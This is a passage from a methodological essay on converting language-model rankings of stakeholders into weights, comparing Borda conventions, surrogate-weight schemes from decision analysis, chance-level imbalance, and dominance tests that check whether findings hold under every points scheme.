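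For S items, the factor is (S + 1)/(S − 1). It is 1.67 for four items, 1.22 for ten and 1.11 for twenty, so the choice matters most for the short lists that researchers typically use for stakeholders and values. Last place can also receive a value other than 0 or 1. Points of 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10 are also evenly spaced and give the same order, but they would give Park's base model an imbalance of only 0.08 (own arithmetic). The absolute size of an imbalance therefore means little unless the reader knows which points were used to calculate it.

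Studies of language models often use the zero-based version. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), which proposes a way of training models on ranked answers, has a formula that gives five answers weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If a study doesn't state its convention, readers can often work it out by adding up the average scores. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) gives five versions of a Llama model average Borda scores of 2.328, 2.171, 1.880, 1.842 and 1.779. Last place must have earned 0, because these scores add up to 10 and would have added up to 15 if last place had earned 1 point (own arithmetic).

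If we pick one run at random and then two of its items at random, an item's zero-based weight is the probability that it is one of the two and ranks higher. In the twenty-run example, each run has six possible pairs, which makes 120 in all. A ranks higher in 27 of them, B in 46, C in 36 and D in 11, and dividing by 120 gives the zero-based weights in the table (own arithmetic). The weights sum to one because every pair has exactly one higher-ranked item.

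Several studies use a closely related number, the probability that an item beats a randomly chosen opponent. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) calls this the item's score, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* calls it the Borda count. It equals the zero-based weight multiplied by S/2. At 0.5, an item wins as often as it loses, however long the list is. In Park's experiment, the probability for shareholders falls from 0.80 in the base model to 0.50 after further training, while for customers it rises from 0.53 to 0.78 (own arithmetic). These probabilities are easier to explain than weights of 0.279 and 0.199.

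This interpretation also lets a researcher check a ranking task by asking the model about every pair of items separately, calculating each item's share of wins, and comparing the result with the rankings on the same scale. Any difference would come from sampling noise or from the way the model answers the two kinds of question, not from the points.

A stakeholder's Borda weight still depends on which others are on the list. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) defines the normalised Borda count as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a response to an alternative drawn from some distribution. With a list of five stakeholders, the alternative is equally likely to be any of the other four. If the researcher splits communities into local residents and local government, the weights of all the other stakeholders will change, even if the model still ranks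 them in the same order.

One-based points have an advantage when the weights will be used to allocate money or attention. Zero-based points give an item that comes last in every run a weight of zero, which may be harsher than a forced ranking can justify. One-based points always give that item a positive weight, although its size, 1/15 with five items, depends only on the convention.

### Which results depend on the convention

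The choice between one-based and zero-based points changes absolute sizes and the ratios between weights, but not the order of the items, the relative sizes of the gaps, or the statistical significance of a difference in mean weight. In a single ranking of five items, the top weight is five times the bottom weight with one-based points, but with zero-based points the bottom weight is zero and the ratio is undefined. A statement such as "the model gives customers twice the weight of communities" therefore needs to be accompanied by the points scheme.

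When Borda averages are divided by another quantity, the number of points given for last place can affect the order. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (Theerthala, 2025) had language models rank the financial advice of eight systems and averaged each system's Borda points, with last place worth 0. To measure efficiency, it then divided each average by the system's size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On this measure, a 7-billion-parameter system and a 12-billion-parameter system were virtually tied for the plausibility of their advice. Starting the points at 1 instead of 0 would add 1 to every average, which is worth 0.14 per billion parameters to the smaller system and 0.08 to the larger one (own arithmetic). The smaller system would then be ahead with the same rankings.

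Lark's measure of consensus has the same problem. In the example with three unanimous stakeholders, the measure falls from 0.82 to 0.41 if last place earns 1 point (my calculation).

For imbalance, the simplest remedy is to divide by the largest possible value. The result is 0.55 in the twenty-run example under either convention, and 0.79 and 0.75 for Park's two models. With any evenly spaced points, 0 means that all the mean ranks are equal, and 1 means that no item ranks above the middle in one run and below it in another. The result can be 1 even if the rankings differ, for example if the top two of four items swap places in half the runs (own arithmetic). Park's conclusion that the imbalance hardly changed therefore doesn't depend on the points for last place, but it could still depend on the points being evenly spaced.

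### Imbalance from chance alone

A model with no preferences will still show some imbalance in a finite sample. If it ranks five items at random 50 times, each mean rank has a standard error of 0.20 places. The average absolute error is about 0.8 times that, or 0.16 places. The total over five items is 0.80 places, and dividing by 15 gives an imbalance of about 0.05 (own arithmetic), or 0.08 with zero-based points. Each figure is 13% of the maximum for its scoring scheme.

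Imbalance adds up absolute values, so weights that come out too high and weights that come out too low both increase the total instead of cancelling out. The chance level is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. With one-based points, it is about 0.027 for 200 runs and 0.019 for 400. In the twenty-run example, which has four items, it is about 0.08, compared with an observed imbalance of 0.22 (own arithmetic).

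Park's imbalances of 0.316 and 0.300 are far above the chance level, so the models clearly had leanings. It is less clear that the two imbalances differ, because the gap is only 0.016 and an item with a true weight of exactly 0.200 adds about 0.011 to the imbalance of a 50-run sample by chance. Park gives confidence intervals for the differences in weights but not for the imbalances. A rough calculation suggests that the standard error of the gap is 0.01 or slightly more (own arithmetic), so the data are compatible with no change in imbalance, a small fall, or a slight rise.

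This fits Park's claim that training did little to even out the priorities. It wouldn't support a claim that training reduced the imbalance by 5%, although the two point estimates imply it.

### One decision at a time or all together

With several scenarios, a researcher can calculate the imbalance for each one and average the results, or average the weights over all scenarios first and calculate a single imbalance. The first method never gives a smaller figure than the second, because opposite preferences cancel out when the weights are averaged. Suppose there are eight scenarios, and a model always gives one ranking in four of them and the exact reverse in the other four. Its eight imbalances average 0.40, but its averaged weights are all equal, so their imbalance is zero (own arithmetic).

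The average over decisions measures how one-sided the model is in a typical decision, while the pooled figure measures whether it favours the same stakeholders across all decisions. With 50 runs in each of eight decisions, chance contributes about 0.05 to the average and about 0.02 to the pooled figure (own arithmetic).

Park defines imbalance for a single decision but reports one figure for each model, without saying which method produced it. The published mean ranks provide some evidence. The total excess of weights above 0.200 must equal the total shortfall of those below it, so imbalance is twice the total excess. An imbalance of 0.316 needs a total excess of 0.158. In the base model's pooled weights, shareholders contribute 0.079 and customers 0.008, so the other three stakeholders would have to contribute the remaining 0.071. Only one of them can be above 0.200, since two would leave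 the third below the minimum weight of 0.067. That stakeholder would have a weight of 0.271. By the same calculation, only one other stakeholder can be above 0.200 in the further-trained version, with a weight of 0.275 (own arithmetic).

If that stakeholder is employees in both versions, their weight rose by only 0.004, or 0.06 of a place. Such a small change would probably not be statistically significant with 400 runs per version, yet Park reports a significant shift for employees. If the stakeholder was communities or sustainability in the base model and employees afterwards, then communities or sustainability would have lost a lot of weight, but Park lists neither among the significant shifts. The figures therefore fit the reported shifts better if they are averages over the eight decisions.

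On that reading, Park's conclusion applies to the typical decision. The pooled imbalance could be from 0.17 to 0.316 for the base model and from 0.15 to 0.300 after further training (my calculation from the mean ranks). Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell whether training made the model more balanced across decisions without the numerical values of all five pooled weights for each version.

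### The balancing threshold

Park also uses imbalance to ask how much a model's behaviour would have to change before it treated the stakeholders equally. Let p₀ be the model's weight vector under neutral wording and p its weight vector under some other prompt. Park measures the distance between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

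D = Σ pₛ ln(pₛ / p₀ₛ),

where the sum runs over the stakeholders and the unit is the nat. The vendor's training is assumed to limit D to some budget κ. An organisation can move the model around within this budget by changing its prompts, but it can't enlarge the budget.

A result called Pinsker's inequality says that the absolute differences between p and p₀ add up to at most √(2κ). Suppose the model starts with an imbalance of I, and the organisation will accept an imbalance of up to ε. The weights then have to move by a total of at least I − ε, which is possible only if √(2κ) is at least that large. Rearranging gives Park's balancing threshold:

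κ ≥ ½ (I − ε)²

whenever I is greater than ε. If the imbalance is already within the tolerance, the threshold is zero.

With no tolerance, Park's imbalances give thresholds of 0.050 nats for the base model and 0.045 after further training. Zero-based points multiply the imbalance by 1.5 and the threshold by 1.5² = 2.25, so the same rankings give 0.112 and 0.101. If the organisation accepts an imbalance of 0.10 under either convention, switching to zero-based points raises the base model's threshold from 0.023 to 0.070, a factor of three (own arithmetic). A tolerance therefore has to be specific to a points scheme.

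The two thresholds are consistent. Park proves that a limit on how far the model's answers can change also limits how far the weights can change, and the proof holds for both one-based and zero-based points. Each threshold is a minimum, and crossing it does not guarantee that balance is possible. When the tolerance is zero, both versions describe the same goal of equal mean ranks, so the higher threshold is more informative. One-based points understate the required budget because they compress the weights.

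The understatement can be severe. Since one-based imbalance for five items can't exceed 0.40, the threshold can't exceed 0.08 nats. If a model gives the same ranking in every run, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from any behaviour that includes a second ranking is infinite. No finite budget could bring that model to balance, yet its threshold is still only 0.08. Park's other experiment has a similar threshold for reversing a choice between two options. There, a model that picks one option 90% of the time needs at least 0.51 nats to reverse. A threshold of 0.08 corresponds to a model that picks its favoured option just 69% of the time (own arithmetic). Placing the two kinds of threshold side by side would make stakeholder priorities look much easier to change than they may be.

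The thresholds also need to be compared with how far a prompt can move the weights. Park's ranking experiment did not measure this because it used only neutral prompts. Park writes that balanced consideration is "not nearby" when the starting weights are concentrated, but the experiment doesn't test whether a simple instruction to consider all five stakeholders equally would produce it. Repeating the eight decisions with that instruction, and with prompts that emphasise one stakeholder at a time, would show how much of the imbalance an organisation can change through prompting.

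## Other points schemes and what they assume

The Borda count makes the step from second place to first worth as much as the step from fifth to fourth. A ranking can't show whether this is right, because it records only the order. Other points schemes put bigger steps at the top or bottom of the list, and each suits some patterns of priorities better than others.

### The main schemes

In the table, S is the number of items and k is the rank. The weights come from a single ranking of five items. The last column divides the gain from moving from second place to first by the gain from moving from fifth to fourth (own calculation).

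| Scheme | Points at rank k | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Top gap ÷ bottom gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-based Borda | S − k + 1 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 1 |
| Zero-based Borda | S − k | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 | 1 |
| First place only | 1 for first, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
| All but last | 0 for last, otherwise 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
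| Harmonic (Dowdall) | 1/k | 0.438 | 0.219 | 0.146 | 0.109 | 0.088 | 10 |
| Geometric, ratio ½ | (½)^(k−1) | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.129 | 0.065 | 0.032 | 8 |
| Squared Borda points | (S − k + 1)² | 0.455 | 0.291 | 0.164 | 0.073 | 0.018 | 3 |
| Logarithmic discount | 1/log₂(k + 1) | 0.339 | 0.214 | 0.170 | 0.146 | 0.131 | 8.4 |
| Rank-order centroid | 1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/S | 0.457 | 0.257 | 0.157 | 0.090 | 0.040 | 4 |
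| Sum-reciprocal | 1/k + (S − k + 1)/S | 0.379 | 0.246 | 0.177 | 0.123 | 0.076 | 2.8 |

Nauru uses the harmonic scheme, which is also named after Desmond Dowdall, the official who devised it in 1971. The logarithmic discount comes from search engine evaluation, where the points represent how much attention a reader gives each position in a list of results. The sum-reciprocal scheme adds harmonic points to Borda points, after scaling each so that first place earns 1. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, treat it as a compromise between two accounts of how people hold priorities in mind.

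Two of the rows belong to families with an adjustable setting. A geometric scheme can use any ratio between 0 and 1. A ratio close to 1 spaces the points almost evenly and orders the items much as the Borda count does, while a ratio close to 0 counts little except first places. The other family raises Borda points to any positive power. Large powers also count little except first places, and powers below 1 make the gaps between points wider at the bottom of the ranking than at the top.

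The gaps between a scheme's weights determine the order of the items, so the weights alone can be misleading. The logarithmic discount looks flat because it gives first place 0.339, almost the same as one-based Borda, and every other place at least 0.131. But an equal share of 0.131 for every item makes up about two-thirds of the total weight (own arithmetic) and has no effect on the order. The gaps are nearly as top-heavy as those of the harmonic scheme. In the twenty-run example, both schemes put A second, whereas the Borda count puts it third (own arithmetic).

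### The strengths behind the ranks

Suppose each item has some strength in each run, and the ranking lists the items from strongest to weakest without revealing the strengths. The natural number of points for second place is then the average strength of whichever item comes second, and likewise for the other places. A points scheme is a guess about these averages. With more runs, we can estimate more precisely how often each item lands in each place, but this doesn't correct a wrong guess about the average strengths.

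Laplace's justification for the Borda count assumes that the items' strengths are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Five such strengths divide the interval into six gaps. By symmetry, every gap has the same average length, 1/6. The weakest item is one gap above zero and the strongest is five gaps above zero, so the average strengths from first place to last are 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Their ratio, 5 : 4 : 3 : 2 : 1, matches the one-based Borda scheme. For S items, the average strength at rank k is (S − k + 1)/(S + 1). The argument supports giving last place 1 point rather than 0, because even the weakest item's average strength is above zero.

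*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* gives a formula for the distribution of strength at each rank, given any continuous distribution of strengths. In Laplace's case, the probability density of strength u at rank k is proportional to u^(S−k)(1 − u)^(k−1). For second place out of five, the density is proportional to u³(1 − u) and the mean is 4/6, in agreement with the argument from equal gaps.

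A different starting point leads to the rank-order centroid. Suppose the strengths are shares of a fixed total, such as 100 points to divide between five stakeholders, and every possible division is equally likely. Once the order is known, the possible weight vectors form a region with five corners: all the weight on the first item, equal weight on the first two, equal weight on the first three, and so on up to equal weight on all five. As Llamazares (2024) explains in *Ranking voting systems and surrogate weights*, the centre of this region is the average of its corners. First place therefore gets

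(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5 = 0.457.

Last place has a positive weight at only one corner, where it is 1/5, so it gets 0.040.

Danielson and Ekenberg attribute the difference between the two results to the fixed total. Someone dividing 100 points among five items has no choice about the last item once the other four are set, whereas someone rating each item separately chooses all five numbers freely. This explanation seems incomplete, because separate ratings also become shares of a fixed total once the analyst divides them by their sum. The shape of the distribution matters more. Independent strengths produce exactly the centroid if they follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones are rare but have no upper limit. Uniform strengths have a ceiling, which keeps the strongest item from getting far ahead of the second.

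Other assumptions about how the strengths are distributed lead to other schemes. If the strengths follow a bell curve, the average positions of five items are 1.16, 0.50, 0, −0.50 and −1.16 standard deviations from the mean. The gaps at the two ends are about a third larger than those in the middle (own arithmetic). None of the schemes in the table has this pattern, which would suit a model with one clear favourite, one clear least favourite and only slight preferences among the rest.

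The one-based Borda weights can also be justified without probabilities. Suppose a researcher requires each place to be worth at least some minimum amount more than the next, and last place to be worth at least that amount. Llamazares shows that as this minimum rises, the set of acceptable weight vectors shrinks until only the one-based Borda weights remain, which for five items happens at a minimum of 1/15. A researcher who wants every difference in rank to count, and knows nothing else about the strengths, therefore has a reason to choose Borda.

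All these arguments treat the items as interchangeable before ranking, but stakeholders are not interchangeable. If a language model slightly favors shareholders in every run, they earn the full points for first place each time. Statistical models such as Plackett–Luce instead infer each item's strength from how often the order changes between runs, though they have their own assumptions.

### The same formulas in decision analysis

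Decision analysts arrived at several of these schemes while working on a different problem, how to choose between options such as sites for a power station. They score each option on several criteria, multiply each score by the weight of its criterion, and add up the results. People find exact weights hard to state but can usually rank the criteria, so analysts calculate "surrogate weights" from the ranking. They call one-based Borda weights "rank-sum" weights, harmonic weights "rank-reciprocal" weights, and powers of Borda points "rank-exponent" weights. The usual reference for all three is a 1981 article by Stillwell, Seaver and Edwards.

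Stillwell and Edwards had already tested the formulas on real decisions in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (1979). They wanted to know when analysts could skip weighting and treat all criteria as equal. In one example, a buyer's true weights for four features of a car are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. One car scores 89, 85, 28 and 63 on these features, and another scores 37, 77, 99 and 96. The true weights favour the first car by 78.7 to 65.1, but equal weights favour the second. Rank-sum weights, with the tied features sharing their points, are 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. Like the true weights, they favour the first car, by 74.6 to 69.2 (own arithmetic).

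Evidence from actual decisions mostly favoured the rank-based formulas. In one decision, members of the Los Angeles school board had judged the importance of many criteria for comparing seven desegregation plans. Stillwell and Edwards replaced the board's weights with surrogates and compared the resulting rankings of the plans with the original ranking. For two school years, the rank correlation with the original was between 0.93 and 1.00 for the rank-based formulas, but only 0.69 and 0.62 for equal weights. Every method picked the same best plan.

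Their second case shows how a top-heavy formula can fail. Ten specialists had weighted seven criteria for choosing between six hypothetical nuclear waste sites. Rank-sum weights ordered the sites much as the specialists' weights did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87, compared with 0.73 for equal weights and only 0.33 for rank-reciprocal weights. The specialists gave the most important criterion an average weight of 0.267, while the rank-reciprocal formula gave it 0.386. Averaging probably made the specialists' weights more even, since they often disagreed about which criteria mattered most. With only six sites, a few reversed pairs also change tau a lot.

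The exact spacing may matter less than the right order. Stillwell and Edwards describe an unpublished simulation by Seaver in which the true weights for five criteria were in the ratio 81 : 49 : 25 : 9 : 1. Among the 100 options that no other option beat on every criterion, totals from these weights correlated at 0.96 with totals from the evenly spaced weights 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and at 0.51 with totals from equal weights.

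### Simulations and hit rates

Barron and Barrett introduced a systematic simulation in 1996 that later studies adopted as the standard test. Danielson and Ekenberg describe its four steps:

1. Draw a set of "true" weights at random, note their order, and use each formula to turn that order into surrogate weights.
2. Give every option a random score on every criterion.
3. Find the best option according to the true weights and according to each set of surrogate weights.
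4. Record a hit for a formula if it picks the same option as the true weights.

The hit rate is the share of hits over many thousands of repetitions. Barron and Barrett found that the rank-order centroid was the most accurate, and that rank-reciprocal weights were slightly ahead of rank-sum weights. Their *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996) also reports that all three formulas were surprisingly good at finding the best option. In 2002, Roberts and Goodwin repeated the test and found that rank-sum weights were the most accurate, followed by the centroid and then rank-reciprocal weights.

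The two studies drew the true weights differently. Barron and Barrett made every division of a fixed total equally likely, and the average of these divisions is the centroid. Roberts and Goodwin gave the most important criterion 100 points and drew the others uniformly between 0 and 100. With five criteria, the average points in order are 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, which are the one-based Borda points multiplied by 20 (own arithmetic). In each study, the winning formula matched the way the researchers had drawn the true weights.

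The match with rank-sum weights is close but not exact, because the simulation divides each set of points by its total before using it. With five criteria, the average top weight is 0.347, compared with 0.333 for rank-sum weights and 0.457 for the centroid (own arithmetic).

Danielson and Ekenberg ran both versions, with 100,000 trials for each combination of criteria and options. Their final comparison included the centroid and sum-reciprocal schemes, which both use only the order. The table shows some of the hit rates in per cent.

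| Criteria and options | Centroid, fixed total | Sum-reciprocal, fixed total | Centroid, independent strengths | Sum-reciprocal, independent strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 89.1 |
| 6 and 6 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 80.1 | 85.1 |
| 12 and 12 | 83.4 | 80.2 | 73.4 | 81.7 |

The centroid does better by one to three points when its assumption holds and worse by up to eight when it does not. The sum-reciprocal scheme is therefore safer for someone who doesn't know how the strengths are distributed. A later simulation study, *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (2025), also favours it among the formulas that use only the order. Even the worst figure in the table is far above the 8% expected from choosing at random among twelve options.

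Simulations can't show which assumption is realistic, but weights that people have stated can help. Burk and Nehring (2023) compared eight formulas with a large sample of such weights in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*. Sum-reciprocal weights were closest on average, and a geometric scheme with a ratio of 0.716 did just as well on three of the four measures. Rank-sum weights generally came next, while the centroid did relatively poorly. For five items, the geometric scheme gives 0.350, 0.250, 0.179, 0.128 and 0.092 (own arithmetic), so its top weight is much closer to one-based Borda's 0.333 than to the centroid's 0.457.

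This is the best available reason to think that one-based Borda weights are roughly the right size, but it concerns people weighing criteria for a decision. A language model ranking stakeholders may have a different pattern of preference strengths. Hit rates also measure only whether a formula leads to the right choice between options, which it can do even when its weights are inaccurate. A study that reports the weights as its finding needs to test whether the weights themselves are accurate.

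### Asking the model about the gaps

A researcher can avoid some of the guesswork by collecting information about how much more important each item is than the next. Danielson and Ekenberg also tested formulas that use statements like "slightly more important" or "much more important" between neighbouring items. The formulas place the next item one step lower for "slightly", two for "clearly" and three for "much". If a model ranks customers much above employees and every other item only slightly above the next, the five items occupy steps 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The Borda version of the formula then gives them 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, so customers get a weight of 0.412 instead of 0.333 (own arithmetic). Adding this information to the sum-reciprocal scheme raised its average hit rate from 82.8% to 86.9%.

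The rank-exponent formula needs only one extra number, the weight of the top item. The researcher asks the model for this weight and finds the power of the Borda points that produces it. With five items, a top weight of 0.396 corresponds to a power of 1.5, and the formula then gives the other four weights. The researcher can instead have the model divide 100 points between the items in a separate batch of runs, and use the average share at each rank as the points scheme. Both methods assume that the model's numbers reflect how strongly it prefers each item. If a model habitually answers 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, the shares would mostly reflect a tendency to choose round numbers.

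Judged ratios can be useful even when they contain random error. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) simulated judgements that were right on average but noisy, and in some conditions weights based on judged ratios led to better decisions than weights based on ranks.

Deriving the points from the rankings themselves is riskier. Several methods do this by optimisation. Llamazares shows that with one of them, which makes the lowest total as high as possible, removing candidates who can't win can change the winner. In his example, 20 voters each rank four of six candidates, and candidate D wins. Three of the candidates do worse than candidate B under any scheme the method allows, so they can't win. Removing them changes the optimal points, and C wins instead. Researchers would do better to fix the scheme before they see the results.

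### Choosing by purpose

The Borda count is a sensible default for describing a model's whole order over a short list. It values a one-place move equally anywhere in the ranking, and its results convert directly to mean ranks. Valuing every move equally becomes a weakness in long lists, where the order near the bottom may be close to arbitrary. Among 20 items, rising from 20th to 11th earns as many points as rising from 10th to first. The centroid or harmonic scheme would reduce the influence of the lower places.

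A researcher who wants to know which item a model will put first should report the top-choice share, the only scheme in the table that estimates the probability of each item coming first. It is noisy because it ignores everything below first place. In the twenty-run example, A's share of 45% has a standard error of 11 percentage points (own arithmetic). If the model will have to name a single item, the researcher should ask for just one in some runs, since the answer may differ from the top of a full ranking.

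The lower places are more useful when the rankings are evidence about something else, such as which answer to a question is correct. Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026), in *VisConf*, sampled up to 32 answers per question from models that read images. In one comparison, they ranked the answers by the model's confidence and gave each answer a number of votes equal to its Borda points raised to a power. Accuracy averaged 52.8% when only the top-ranked answer counted, 55.4% when all answers had equal votes, 55.6% with a power of 0.3 and 55.7% with a power of 1.2. Including the lower-ranked answers raised accuracy by almost three percentage points, while changing the power made very little difference.

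Top-heavy schemes are poorly suited to studying which stakeholder a model neglects, because they barely distinguish last place from second-to-last. The all-but-last scheme distinguishes only last place from the rest. In the twenty-run example, it gives A the lowest weight, 0.150, followed by D at 0.183. Reporting how often each item comes last conveys the same information more clearly, with A last in 55% of runs and D in 45%. The difference is two runs out of 20, so it would take many more runs to establish which of the two the model ranks last more often (own arithmetic).

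## Testing whether a finding depends on the points

A researcher could rescore the rankings with three or four of these schemes and see whether the finding holds, but an untried scheme might still give a different answer. For the order of any two items, a small table of shares covers every possible points scheme.

### A test that covers every scheme

An item's *top-k share* is the fraction of runs in which it is among the first k items, so its top-1 share is its top-choice share. Item X scores at least as high as item Y under every points scheme exactly when X's top-k share is at least as high as Y's for every k.

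The proof rests on the fact that every points scheme is a sum of simpler ones, which give 1 point to each of the first k places and nothing to the rest. Zero-based Borda points for four items split up like this:

(3, 2, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 1, 0).

Other schemes use the same pieces in different amounts. Harmonic points multiplied by 12 are 12, 6, 4 and 3, which equal

6 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 2 × (1, 1, 0, 0) + 1 × (1, 1, 1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1, 1, 1).

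The multipliers 6, 2 and 1 are the gaps in points between neighbouring places. They can't be negative, because a worse place never gets more points than a better one. The final piece gives every item the same 3 points, so it doesn't affect the order.

Let w₁ to w₄ be the points for the four places and T₁ to T₃ an item's top-k shares. The item's average points are then

w₄ + (w₁ − w₂)T₁ + (w₂ − w₃)T₂ + (w₃ − w₄)T₃.

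If X's share is at least as high as Y's for every k, each term is at least as large for X, and so is the total. If Y's share is higher for some k, Y comes out ahead under the scheme that gives 1 point to each of the first k places and 0 to the others. The same argument works for any number of items.

This relation between X and Y is a form of stochastic dominance, which compares uncertain quantities without fixing how much each outcome is worth. Stein, Mizzi and Pfaffenberger applied it to ranked voting in *A stochastic dominance analysis of ranked voting systems with scoring* (1994), where they worked out every order of the candidates that a change of points could produce, with examples from sports competitions. Montes, Rademaker and colleagues (2020), in *A correspondence between voting procedures and stochastic orderings*, point out that this approach can leave two candidates incomparable.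 This is a drawback in an election, which needs a winner, but it is useful in a robustness test because it means that some schemes favour one item and some favour the other.

### The twenty-run example

The top-k shares in the twenty-run example are as follows (own arithmetic).

| Item | First | First two | First three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 25% | 55% | 100% |
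| D | 0% | 0% | 55% |

B's share is at least as high as C's in every column, and C's is at least as high as D's, so no points scheme can put C above B or D above C, although a scheme that gives two places the same points can produce a tie. A has the highest share in the first column and the lowest in the last. Changing the points can therefore move only A relative to the other items, and it can take any of the four places, as the next table shows (own arithmetic).

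| Place of A | Example of points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 45 | 44 | 31 | 0 |
| Second | 12, 6, 4, 3 (harmonic) | 141 | 156 | 132 | 71 |
| Third | 3, 2, 1, 0 (Borda) | 27 | 46 | 36 | 11 |
| Last | 10, 9, 9, 0 | 90 | 186 | 185 | 99 |

If last place earns nothing, A's total is 9 times the points for first place, and B's is 6 times the points for first plus 14 times the points for second. A therefore beats B only if first place is worth more than 14/3 (about 4.7) times as much as second. Any scheme that meets this condition also puts A ahead of C and D. A finishes last overall only if the points gap between third and last place is more than 4.5 times the gap between first and third (own arithmetic).

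A researcher can report these break-even points instead of a single conclusion. Readers who think first place deserves five times the points of second can then conclude that A is the model's top priority. Most readers would probably find that ratio extreme, since the harmonic and geometric schemes in the previous section make first place worth only twice as much as second.

Whether last place gets one point or zero can affect the order once the points are raised to a power. Squaring one-based Borda points gives 16, 9, 4 and 1, and A comes third with 155 points to C's 170. Squaring zero-based points gives 9, 4, 1 and 0, and A comes second with 81 points to C's 78 (own arithmetic). Squaring makes the top gap 2.3 times the bottom gap with one-based points and 5 times with zero-based points. A study that uses powers of Borda points therefore has to state which version it started from, even if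 it reports only the order.

Splitting a scheme into pieces also shows how far the weights can vary. An item's weight under any scheme is an average of its weights under the pieces, one of which gives all items equal weight. A's weights under the pieces are 0.45, 0.225, 0.15 and 0.25, so no points scheme can give it less than 0.15 or more than 0.45. The ranges are 0.25 to 0.50 for B, 0.25 to 0.33 for C and 0 to 0.25 for D (own arithmetic). C's range is narrow enough to support a claim about the size of its weight, but A's is too wide.

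A researcher who has to name a single top priority can use the rule proposed in *Robust Winner Determination in Positional Scoring Rules with Uncertain Weights* (Viappiani, 2020), which chooses the item with the smallest worst-case loss. The points run from 1 for first place to 0 for last, and an item's loss under a scheme is how far its total falls short of the highest. Over the twenty runs, B's worst loss is 3 points, when only first places count, compared with 9 for C, 11 for A and 20 for D (own arithmetic). B is therefore the safest answer for a researcher who doesn't want to defend a particular scheme.

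### How many orders one set of rankings can give

Changing the points can produce four different orders in the twenty-run example, not counting ties. The mathematician Donald Saari proved in 1992 that a single set of rankings of n items can produce up to n! − (n − 1)! orders without ties, depending only on the points. Here n! is the number of ways to arrange n items. The maximum is 4 of the 6 possible orders for three items, 18 of 24 for four and 96 of 120 for five.

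The case of three items can be checked by hand. Let first place earn 1 point, second place t points and last place 0. As t rises from 0 to 1, the difference between any two items' totals changes linearly, so it can switch sign at most once. Three items form three pairs, so the ranking can change at most three times, which allows at most four different orders.

These figures are maximums for specially built data. Each pair in which one item dominates the other rules out some orders, and the fixed order of B, C and D reduces the 18 to 4. An item that comes last in every run, as Agency did in the ranking task of Lau and colleagues, comes last or ties for last under every scheme. The number of orders left after the dominance test is a good summary of how much the choice of points could matter.

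### Leaving out unlikely schemes

The full test includes schemes that few researchers would use, such as 10, 9, 9 and 0 points. Viappiani also considers a smaller family, called convex, in which the gap in points between one place and the next is at least as large as the gap below it. Sports competitions, including Formula One and the alpine skiing World Cup, often use convex schemes. All the schemes in the previous section's table are convex except the one that gives 1 point to every place but the last.

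Testing the convex schemes requires only the running totals of the top-k shares (the first share, the sum of the first two, and so on). X scores at least as high as Y under every convex scheme exactly when each of X's running totals is at least as high as Y's. The proof is the same as before but uses different pieces. For four items, these are (1, 0, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 1, 0).

In the twenty-run example, A's running totals are 0.45, 0.90 and 1.35, and D's are 0, 0 and 0.55. A's total is higher at every step, so A beats D under every convex scheme and can't come last. B's totals are 0.30, 1.30 and 2.30, and C's are 0.25, 0.80 and 1.80. A starts above both and ends below both, so it can still come first, second or third, depending on the convex scheme (own arithmetic).

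### Allowing for sampling error

The dominance test treats the observed shares as exact. B has 30% of first places and C has 25%, a difference of one run in twenty. C would have more first places than B in roughly a third of bootstrap resamples (own arithmetic, using a normal approximation). C's lead over D is much safer, because C ranks higher in every observed run. Repeating the dominance test on each resample shows how often each conclusion holds.

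The test compares several shares for every pair of items, so some apparent crossings, or the lack of them, will be due to chance. A careful analysis therefore needs intervals that cover all the comparisons together. In *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026) had language models assess 474 reviews of four London restaurants and 600 reviews of twelve in Madrid, asking about each review several times. The averages produced a ranking in each city, but there was no clear single best restaurant once the intervals covered all pairs together. The study averaged ratings instead of rank points, but the same problem applies to rank points, because an order can hold under every points scheme and still be too uncertain to report as a finding.

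### Park's rankings rescored

Park published first-place shares and mean ranks for only two of the five stakeholders, shareholders and customers. These figures are enough to test Park's claim that further training reversed the order of these two. With five items, the top-1 to top-4 shares add up to 5 minus the mean rank, so the last running total is known exactly. Top-k shares can't fall as k rises or exceed 100%, which limits the totals in between. The table shows the results (own arithmetic from Park's figures).

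| Places counted | Shareholders, base | Customers, base | Shareholders, after training | Customers, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Running total to 2 | at least 1.38 | at most 0.76 | at most 0.85 | at least 1.12 |
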